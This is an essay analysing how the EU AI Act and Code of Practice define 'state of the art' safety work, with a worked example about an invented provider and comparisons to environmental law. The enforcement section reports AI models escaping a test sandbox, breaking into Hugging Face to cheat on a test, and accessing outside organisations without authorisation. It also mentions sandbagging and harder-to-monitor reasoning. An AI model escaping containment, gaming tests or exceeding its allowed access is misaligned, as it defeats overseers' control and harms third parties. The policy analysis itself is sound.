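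Few companies will have to follow both definitions for the same product, because the standardisation request concerns high-risk systems and the Code concerns models. The conflict matters more for Article 55, which doesn't define the phrase. In a dispute over outdated tests, a provider could cite the standardisation request and argue that a phrase should have the same meaning throughout one Act. It could add that Article 55 mentions "standardised" protocols, and a method usually becomes a standard only after it is widely accepted. The AI Office could reply that Article 8 includes "generally acknowledged" and Article 55 doesn't, so the legislature presumably wanted something more demanding for the most capable models. The AI Office's argument fits the text better, but the word "standardised" makes it hard to read Article 55 as a duty to use experimental methods.

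### Where the Code requires the state of the art

The Code requires state-of-the-art work for some tasks and only "appropriate" measures for others. The tasks include creating a safety framework, a document setting out how a provider will assess and limit severe risks, and model elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools or retraining it not to refuse. They also include risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns that harm a probability and severity.

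| Task | Required level | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | State of the art, with updates to keep it there | Measures 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Model evaluations | At least state of the art | Measure 3.2 |
| Model elicitation | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.2 |
| Risk modelling | At least state of the art | Measure 3.3 |
| Risk estimation | At least state of the art | Measure 3.4 |
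| Testing whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.3 |
| Writing risk scenarios | Appropriate | Measure 2.2 |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate | Measure 3.5 |
| Safety mitigations | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust against attack | Measure 5.1 |
| Security mitigations | Appropriate, including listed measures or equivalents | Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4 |

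Providers must measure the danger with the most advanced methods but may be able to reduce it with ordinary ones. US water law, by contrast, sets fixed test methods and holds treatment to a "best available" standard.

The Code's arrangement has two reasons behind it. If a weak test misses a dangerous ability, the provider won't know that it needs a mitigation. The right mitigation also depends on how the provider releases the model, so Measure 5.1 requires providers to take their release strategy into account. A filter works on a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter. This explains why the Code doesn't name one best mitigation for everybody, but not why two providers that both run their models on their own servers should be free to use filters of very different quality.

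The rules on security against theft are more specific. Appendix 4 lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of at least 256 bits and sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep a model away from other systems. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But each release of a more capable open model also exempts any less capable models from the commitment.

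### What "appropriate" allows

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art", or something more innovative. A provider can therefore satisfy Measure 5.1 with best practice if that is good enough for the purpose. Best practice depends on what a handful of companies accept, so those companies have some influence over the minimum they must meet. If none of them thinks an expensive filter is worth running, the filter isn't best practice, and a provider that doesn't use it can cite the other companies' practice in its defence.

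Recital (a), one of the statements of principle at the start of the chapter, limits this leeway. Samwald and colleagues write there that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, except when a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This test is hard to pass, though a provider might do so for biological weapons if thorough elicitation showed that its model knew almost no biology. A provider whose model can solve laboratory problems would have great difficulty, because a merely adequate filter reduces the risk without ruling it out.

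How far the recital binds providers is debatable. It is not one of the Measures, and the word "often" implies that best practice is sometimes enough. Recital (c) also says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Under recital (i), however, every Measure is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The stricter reading seems more faithful to recital (a), because its exception would have little purpose if providers could choose best practice whenever they liked. The AI Office has not yet issued a formal decision on the point.

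Measure 10.1 lets the AI Office examine such choices. A provider that relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to comply must keep track of its reasons for choosing it. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations and safety mitigations. The AI Office can request all of this, but the provider doesn't have to gather its reasons in one place until then.

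Measure 10.1 imposes a much lighter duty than the top-down method for US air permits, because the provider must explain why it chose its method but need not list the methods it rejected. A provider could sensibly defend its filter without mentioning a better one, and AI Office staff would notice only if they already knew about the alternative.

### One provider and one risk

Larkfield, an invented company, has signed the Code and plans to offer a new model through its own servers. It must consider the risk that somebody will use the model to make a biological weapon, because the Code requires every signatory to examine four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The figures below are also invented.

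Larkfield begins with its safety framework, which defines measurable tiers of biological risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The lowest tier covers models that can explain published science, the middle tier covers models that can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous pathogen, and the highest covers models that can guide a novice. Larkfield describes the mitigations that each tier would require. The framework as a whole must be state of the art, so Larkfield compares it with other companies' frameworks and recent research. Larkfield must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

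The company then writes a scenario in which the attacker has a biology degree, a small budget and some tricks from the internet for getting round refusals. When Larkfield's staff give the model 100 laboratory tasks, it refuses many of them and solves only 30. This test is not enough, because the Code requires them to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the attacker in the scenario could. It also requires them to minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The staff retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses, connect it to biology software and let it work for longer. The copy solves 72 tasks, which puts the model in the middle tier.

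Under the Code, the people who do this work need relevant qualifications or experience, enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Larkfield must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

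Larkfield next estimates the probability and severity of an attack. It must use a method that is at least state of the art, but the Code allows results in words as well as numbers, and gives "moderate" as an example of a risk score. Larkfield reports a low probability and a very high impact. Even the most advanced method for this task may give the AI Office little it can check.

Larkfield concludes that the risk would be unacceptable without a mitigation, and it can choose between two filters. Most leading providers use the older one, which stops 90 of 100 known attacks. A competitor has published a newer design that stops 98 but costs more to run. Larkfield prefers the older filter, which might be "appropriate" because it is best practice. Recital (a) is an obstacle to this choice, because a filter that lets ten attacks through can't conclusively rule out the risk.

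Larkfield must also test its choice with techniques that are at least state of the art. Its testers try a new automated attack, which gets past the older filter in 45 of 100 attempts and the newer one in 8. That result makes the older filter very hard to justify under Measure 5.1, which requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The duty to use advanced tests can therefore push a provider towards an advanced mitigation that the Code doesn't directly require. But the Code gives no figure for "sufficiently robust". If the new attack had got past the older filter only 15 times, Larkfield and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether the filter was robust enough.

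Suppose Larkfield adopts the newer filter. It records its reasons under Measure 10.1 and describes the filter and its limitations in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the day of release. The report must justify the decision to release the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see some of what the model did.

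### Signatories and non-signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means.

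The Code's objectives state that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its obligations under the Act. The AI Office could therefore accept that Larkfield followed every Measure and still find that its tests fell short of Article 55.

As of April 2026, the Commission listed 28 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not listed. Providers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show that they do so by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". The Code's definition of "state of the art" doesn't bind them directly, so they can more easily argue for the lower standard in the standardisation request.

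In practice, that room may be small. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the AI Office is using the Code as a benchmark for all providers.

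Signatories reveal fairly little about how they meet the state-of-the-art duties. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code, and that it has discussed their practices with them since 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in an account of its work on labelling AI-generated content, listed its wider safety practices as testing before release, published reports on its models, a network of outside testers and a public specification of how its models should behave. All of these are relevant to the Code, but the list doesn't show whether OpenAI considers a given test best practice or the state of the art. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and their reasons under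 Measure 10.1 can stay private.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

In the first year that Article 55 applied, the Commission could talk to providers but not penalise them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and require a provider to reduce a risk under Article 93. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

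Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, and also for withholding access to a model or information such as test results.

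An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the enforcement procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules on how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a provider can see the file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine. The Commission intends to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these are not enough.

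The AI Office has few people for this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). To judge whether a provider's test is state of the art, someone in that unit has to know what the best laboratories are doing, including their unpublished methods.

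The office can draw on outside help. The European Commission has set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other providers' models. Whistleblowers could be especially useful in enforcing the state-of-the-art duties, because an employee may know that their company had a better test and chose not to run it.

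### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not mean that the Commission suspects a breach.

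By then, two incidents had given the Commission more specific questions to ask. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test, Stan recounts. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, 高 reports.

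OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name the companies. The security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

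The incidents show a risk in the duty to elicit a model's full abilities. Giving a model more tools and removing its safeguards makes the test more accurate, but the model can also do more damage if it escapes. Appendix 3 requires providers to secure evaluations that involve heightened access, and Appendix 4 lists sandboxes among its security measures, although OpenAI's models escaped from one.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers work inside a laboratory. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks from a model's development. The Code is clearer because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but signing it is voluntary. If the lawyers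 are right, the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations but gives the AI Office no firm basis for penalising a provider whose evaluation harms somebody else.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same month, The Future Society and other campaign groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

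As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicts that the office's early choices will determine whether providers treat the Code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture". Investigations into these incidents would first test the rules on containment and security. They might not settle how good a filter has to be, or whether a test that every provider accepts can still count as the state of the art.

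## Who decides which safety practices are state of the art?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice explains how to determine whether a method is state of the art, or how to resolve disagreements between companies about it. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from the University of Oxford and the think tank The Future Society. The decision could be based on developers' common practice, or made by standards bodies, outside experts or the regulator.

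| Decider | What it knows | What it gains from the answer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Unreleased models, unpublished tests, real costs | A standard that is cheap to meet, or one that only the leader can meet | Every company skips the same expensive measure |
| Standards bodies | What the engineers on their committees agree on | Members' employers benefit if the standard fits their own products | The committee agrees after the technique is out of date |
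| Outside experts | Published research, and practice in other dangerous industries | Reputation, funding and paid testing work | They favour methods that don't work on the largest models |
| Regulator | Confidential documents from many providers | A rule that its staff can enforce and defend in court | It has too few specialists to recognise a weak claim |

The AI Office can use fines to enforce its own view of which practices are state of the art, although a provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Its staff still need evidence to form that view, and the easiest evidence to collect is what developers already do.

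### What developers already do

Much of the Code follows what some companies had already promised. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of the Code with companies' own documents. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. But a relevant passage may be only a vague promise, and the paper does not assess whether any company complies.

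In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is negligent. The differences between companies are more informative. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

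This gap was widest in governance, which includes risk committees and internal audit. The best provisions combined would score 75%, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis, they would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance practices that banks and nuclear operators have long used, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a duty to use the state of the art could improve governance quickly, but companies would have fewer good methods to adopt in risk analysis.

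Common practice can also get weaker. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that posed by competitors' models. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic attack possible. If one company lowers its safeguards, companies with clauses like Google DeepMind's and Meta's have a reason to lower theirs, and the Code's "best practice" could then weaken too.

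Some developers publish too little about their safety practices to allow a comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's governance measures with the practices of eight developers, but it lists a safety framework for only five of them. It lists none for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are all Chinese.

A company's signature on the Code also doesn't prove that it is more open. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories did better overall, almost entirely because they documented how customers may use their models, which companies that sell access need to do anyway. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. This result concerns transparency, not the quality of safety work, but it is a reason not to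 assume that signatories are the best performers.

### Too few developers for a useful average

US air pollution law turns a comparison like this into a minimum standard by averaging the best performers, or the best five in a small industry. AI has very few providers to average. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

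Suppose that there are five developers, and that their filters stop 98, 95, 90, 82 and 70 of every 100 test attacks (the figures are invented). The best five are the whole industry, so the floor is the industry's average:

(98 + 95 + 90 + 82 + 70) ÷ 5 = 87

The two weakest developers must improve, but only until their filters stop 87 attacks. No developer has to match the leader, and the leader could switch to a cheaper filter that stops 87. The weakest developer also influences the standard it has to meet. If its filter stopped only 60 attacks, the standard would drop to 85.

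If we add seven developers whose filters stop between 30 and 68 attacks, the original five still set the floor at 87, but nine of the 12 developers are now below it. The formula does more good when many developers lag behind, but it still requires them to reach only 87, while a rule based on the single best performer would require all 12 to reach 98.

The real scores from Stelling and colleagues show the same pattern. The table gives the results of applying several rules to those scores. The "frontier five" are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, which Stelling and colleagues considered the leaders in model capabilities.

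| Rule | Minimum score | Developers that would have to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the best five, counting only the frontier five | 24.8% | 3 of 5 |
| Average of the best five, counting all 12 | 26.4% | 10 of 12 |
| Single best performer | 34% | 11 of 12 |
| Best provision on each criterion | 54% | 12 of 12 |

These scores rate what companies have written down, not how well they carry it out, so a regulator could not use them as limits. But they show how much the choice of rule matters. A rule based on the average of the frontier five would require no improvement from Anthropic or OpenAI, while the last rule would require even Anthropic to raise its score by 20 points.

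A single-best rule could make a lucky result compulsory, because two equally good filters can easily score 98 and 95 by chance on a test of 100 attacks. The leading company may also have an easier job. A company that sells only a coding assistant can refuse every biology question with little harm to its business, but a company with many medical customers can't. Combining the best provisions from different companies avoids relying on one company, but companies would then have to adopt a combination that nobody has tried. Stelling and colleagues caution that a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

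The number of providers may grow. The chairs cite estimates that within a few years, hundreds of models will pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. They urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models. That would spare companies whose models are less dangerous, but leave the AI Office with fewer developers to compare.

### Do developers write their own standard?

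One objection to a standard based on developers' practice is that it lets companies decide what the law demands of them. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. It can happen without corruption, simply because the regulator takes its definitions from the industry. Martino Lena (2026) makes this case in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces because the Code lets providers decide what information is relevant and how to describe it.

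Her examples are decisions that look technical but depend on values. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it chose to count refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This risks overstating the danger in order to avoid missing it. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and relied mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its underlying tendency to behave as intended. Another company might reasonably have delayed the release, and a better test would not settle which company was right.

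Defenders of the developers' role reply that only the companies have the necessary knowledge. They can study a model for months before anyone else sees it, they have unpublished tests, and they know what a filter costs when millions of people use it. The Code's chairs gave this reply some support in 2025, when they wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff. Without such staff, the office would often have to rely on companies' own accounts of what is possible.

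The reply is a good reason to make developers supply evidence, but it doesn't show that they should judge it. Under the Seville process, companies supply the data but do not vote on the conclusions. Developers also know less than the reply suggests. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, companies outside the frontier five got the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may promise more because they are under less pressure to deliver, but a regulator that consulted only the leaders would not hear about their practices.

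Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the steps in a model's life cycle that involve value judgements. Providers would have to record what they decided at each step and why. The Office's staff could then see, for example, that one company had counted refusals as failures when others counted them as successes. This would make companies easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide whether an unusual choice was acceptable.

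### The memo's case for outside experts

Eder and colleagues want outside experts to have a much larger role in judging methods. They argue that acceptance by providers can't be the test of whether a method is state of the art, because the Code's "state of the art" goes beyond what leading providers accept. In their view, the wider expert community has to validate the method, including academics, civil society and independent specialists. Anyone, including a provider, may still propose an advance if the claim has support such as peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts.

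The memo's conclusion is sensible, though the Code's text doesn't require it. The Code does not specify who validates a method, and "beyond best practice" could simply mean "more effective". A provider could accept that reading and still want the industry to judge effectiveness. But if only one company uses a new method, its competitors have not yet accepted it, and they have a reason not to if it is expensive. That would leave the inventor as the only judge within the industry.

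The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) sets out three criteria, which Eder and colleagues base on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability:** providers must be able to adopt the method in practice. The inventor need not publish everything if publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality:** the method must offer the best effectiveness for its burden. If the risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding method at a greater cost.
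- **Verifiability:** independent people must be able to check the claim. This requires clear documentation and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

The availability criterion excludes methods that providers can't yet use, which brings the Code's standard close to the middle level of the *Kalkar* scale.

To illustrate proportionality with numbers (again invented), suppose filter A stops 98% of attacks and adds 5% to the cost of running a model, while filter B stops 97% and adds 10%. B can't be the state of the art, because A is both more effective and cheaper. Filter C stops 99.5% but adds 40%, so effectiveness and cost alone do not decide between A and C. The precautionary principle favours C for biological weapons, but A would probably be enough for a milder risk. Whoever applies the criterion therefore makes a value judgement of the kind Martino Lena describes, which technical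 expertise does not settle.

The memo also proposes that people inside and outside the industry monitor where existing measures fall short, for example because a new risk has appeared. Anyone could then develop a remedy and send the evidence to the AI Office. The office would assess it against the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel if necessary, and announce any change in the state of the art. So outside experts would supply and check much of the evidence, but the regulator would make the formal decision.

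Eder and colleagues recommend that the office issue guidance on measuring effectiveness, open secure channels for evidence, and regularly consult researchers and government AI safety institutes. The panel would give opinions on disputed claims, and the office would keep a public register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. The register would help companies outside the Code, which can't attend meetings for signatories, and researchers who want to know which measures their own techniques must outperform.

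Outside experts have interests too. Bruno Galizzi and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the memo, also worked on the comparison by Stelling and colleagues for the organisation SaferAI. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in that comparison. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for bias. A register would need similar disclosures from anyone who proposes or assesses a method.

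### An open method and a secret one

The Systemic Risk Index is a useful test of the criteria because its inventors have published the code and data. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They took 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, grouped them under the Code's four main risks, and tested 18 models on them. They reworded each question in several ways and placed it in a simulated work situation with added pressure. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted a model's worst result on each question instead of its average.

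The index is clearly available, since any provider can run it. It is also verifiable, because others can repeat the tests and Emmerson and colleagues report their own checks. In one check, a person compared a sample of the altered questions with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, so about one in six may have tested something else.

The difficulty is proportionality. The index requires much less work than weeks of expert testing, but it mainly measures whether a model behaves harmfully, and it relies on a general intelligence index for the model's ability. A provider that ran only this index would not meet the Code's requirement to bring out a model's full abilities, and Emmerson and colleagues do not present it as a complete measure of systemic risk. The AI Office could still treat one part of it, rewording each question and looking at the worst answer, as the state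 of the art. This takes little effort, and a provider that tests only one wording should have to explain why.

Suppose a company has written 300 questions about the practical steps at which beginners usually fail when trying to make a pathogen. It keeps the questions secret because publishing them could show an attacker what to learn, and because future models might pick up the answers in training, which would make the test useless.

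Keeping the test secret from the public doesn't have to count against it. The company could give the AI Office a full copy and let a government institute run it on several models. The claim would be verifiable if the institute's results matched the company's, but it would fail if the company offered only a description and its own results.

Availability is harder, because other providers cannot adopt a test they never see. The inventor could license it to them under strict security rules, or the institute could run it on their models. Without such an arrangement, the AI Office could not fairly penalise a competitor for not using the test, however good it is. The office would also have to examine the claim that security requires secrecy, since a company could make the same claim to protect a commercial advantage.

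### The bodies that exist now

Companies discuss the Code with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. Most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The Taskforce meets at least once a year, can comment on draft guidance, and discusses new research relevant to compliance. It may gather views from outsiders, but only signatories can be members. The public gets a list of members and high-level summaries of the meetings.

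CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company take more risk because competitors may be releasing unsafe systems. Such clauses can weaken common practice, and several companies had written them into their frameworks. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, but the published summary doesn't define an exceptional circumstance. The office also explained how providers can use data on real-world use to assess risk after release.

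The Scientific Panel brings in people from outside the companies. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, particularly on implementing and enforcing the Act, according to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). For each task, the panel's chair and secretariat choose a lead expert and contributors, considering their expertise and possible conflicts of interest. The AI Office runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the research service that also runs the Seville process.

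The panel could take on the role that Eder and colleagues propose with few changes, but its membership rules may hinder it. Under the regulation published on EUR-Lex, at least four-fifths of its members should be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the rule restricts the choice of experts who have worked on the most capable models, though some of those experts are European.

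The Commission has also begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. One of these, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a checklist. This approach suits governance, where Stelling and colleagues found that good practices exist but few AI companies use them. A similar checklist for biological-weapons tests would be harder to write, because no older industry has had to run such tests.

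Standards bodies could eventually have more legal influence than any of these groups. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. But the Commission's existing request for standards does not cover general-purpose models.

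Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading risk management standards usually deal with identifying, evaluating, mitigating and governing risk, though they use different terms. These standards can help a company organise its safety work, but it could follow every step and still choose a weak filter.

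## How is the standard kept up to date?

A list of the best AI safety techniques can go out of date within months. A law that refers instead to a changing standard, such as the "state of the art", stays current, but each provider has to work out what the standard requires. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, call this a classic challenge in regulating fast-changing technologies.

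Article 55 of the AI Act uses open wording for model evaluations, but the Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk is a fixed number. According to Soder and Prović, about 33 models had passed the threshold by July 2025, a wider group than the Code's drafters intended. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but it has to act each time the number becomes outdated.

### Legal objections to open wording

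One objection to dynamic references is that companies don't get fair notice of what the law requires. The Commission can fine a provider for using outdated tests, yet Article 55 doesn't name any acceptable ones. Defenders usually answer that the duty applies to specialised businesses, which can follow research in their field, take advice and ask the regulator. For similar reasons, the US Supreme Court applies a more lenient vagueness test to economic regulation.

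This answer is convincing only if the regulator can give a useful reply. The AI Office can issue guidance and give companies time to adapt. When the Code appeared, the European Commission (2025) said that signatories might need time to implement every measure, and that the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith.

Another objection is that open wording can let private bodies change the law. If a statute requires companies to follow the latest edition of a private technical standard, the committee that writes the standard can alter their legal duties without a vote in parliament. US federal agencies avoid this by adopting a specific edition. Later editions have no legal force until the agency adopts them, which keeps the agency in control but means the rule can become outdated.

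The EU handles the problem differently, by letting companies show compliance without following a harmonised standard and by having the Commission check each standard before it gains legal effect. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) reports that critics still object to drafting behind closed doors and to the influence of large technology companies. The Code's "best practice" is more open to this objection, because it depends directly on what a few companies accept.

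Open wording also creates a risk that officials will judge companies with hindsight. An official who examines a 2026 release in 2028 will know about tests that nobody had in 2026. The usual answer is to judge the company by what it could have known at the time. EU product liability law has a similar defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge then available. The reasons that providers must keep on record under Measure 10.1 would help show what they knew.

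But the Code's duties continue after release. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company discussed earlier, releases its model in March after using the best test then available. In June, researchers publish a much better test that reveals a dangerous ability in similar models. Measure 7.6 requires Larkfield to update its Model Report if new evidence materially undermines its case for accepting the risk, and gives better evaluation methods as an example. The AI Office could therefore penalise Larkfield for ignoring the test after June, but not for failing to use it in March.

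### How long updates take in environmental law

The EU's 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive set a target of updating the Seville process's BAT reference documents at least every eight years. Revising a document takes up most of that time. Figures from 2011 by LAI, the joint committee of Germany's federal and state pollution authorities, show that revisions for industries such as cement, steel, glass and oil refining had taken from about five to more than six years, and several were still unfinished.

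Some documents have stayed in use for much longer than eight years. *Industrial Emissions Directive*, by Eurovent, a trade association for makers of cooling and ventilation equipment, dates the industrial cooling document to 2001 and the energy efficiency document to 2009. On an eight-year cycle, a new cooling document would have been due in 2009, before the present directive existed.

Updating permits adds a further delay. Suppose a better dust filter reaches the market in 2020, after the working group has collected its data but two years before it finishes a new reference document. The group may leave the filter out. If the next document arrives on schedule in 2030 and authorities take the full four years to update permits, existing plants won't have to match the filter's performance until 2034.

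In the US, section 112(d)(6) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its standards for hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years. EPA must revise them "as necessary", taking account of developments in practices, processes and control technologies. It has missed many of these deadlines, and environmental groups have sued to make it act.

The standard can remain behind the cleanest plants even after a review. The D.C. Circuit has accepted that EPA need not recalculate the floor each time, so the formula requires weaker plants to catch up only once. In the earlier example of an industry with 50 plants, the floor was 3 units, the average emissions of the six cleanest. If the six cleanest average only 1 unit eight years later, the limit can stay at 3 unless EPA decides that a revision is necessary.

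The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review its limits at least every five years and revise them if appropriate, but nothing happens automatically if it doesn't. EPA's limits for oil refineries and plastics moulding date from the 1980s.

### Wastewater from power plants

Coal-fired power plants show how a requirement to use the best available technology can leave an old one in place for decades. EPA issued limits for their wastewater in 1974 and revised them in 1977 and 1982. The limits were based on settling ponds, large pits in which solids sink to the bottom. According to EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), the rules for the largest sources of pollution restricted only suspended solids, oil and grease, and not toxic metals such as arsenic and mercury, which ponds remove poorly.

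Tighter air standards then led many power plants to install scrubbers, which wash sulphur dioxide out of flue gas and leave contaminated water behind. This new wastewater made the old water standard less adequate. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Power Plant Effluent Limits* traces some of the industry's new wastewater to such air pollution controls.

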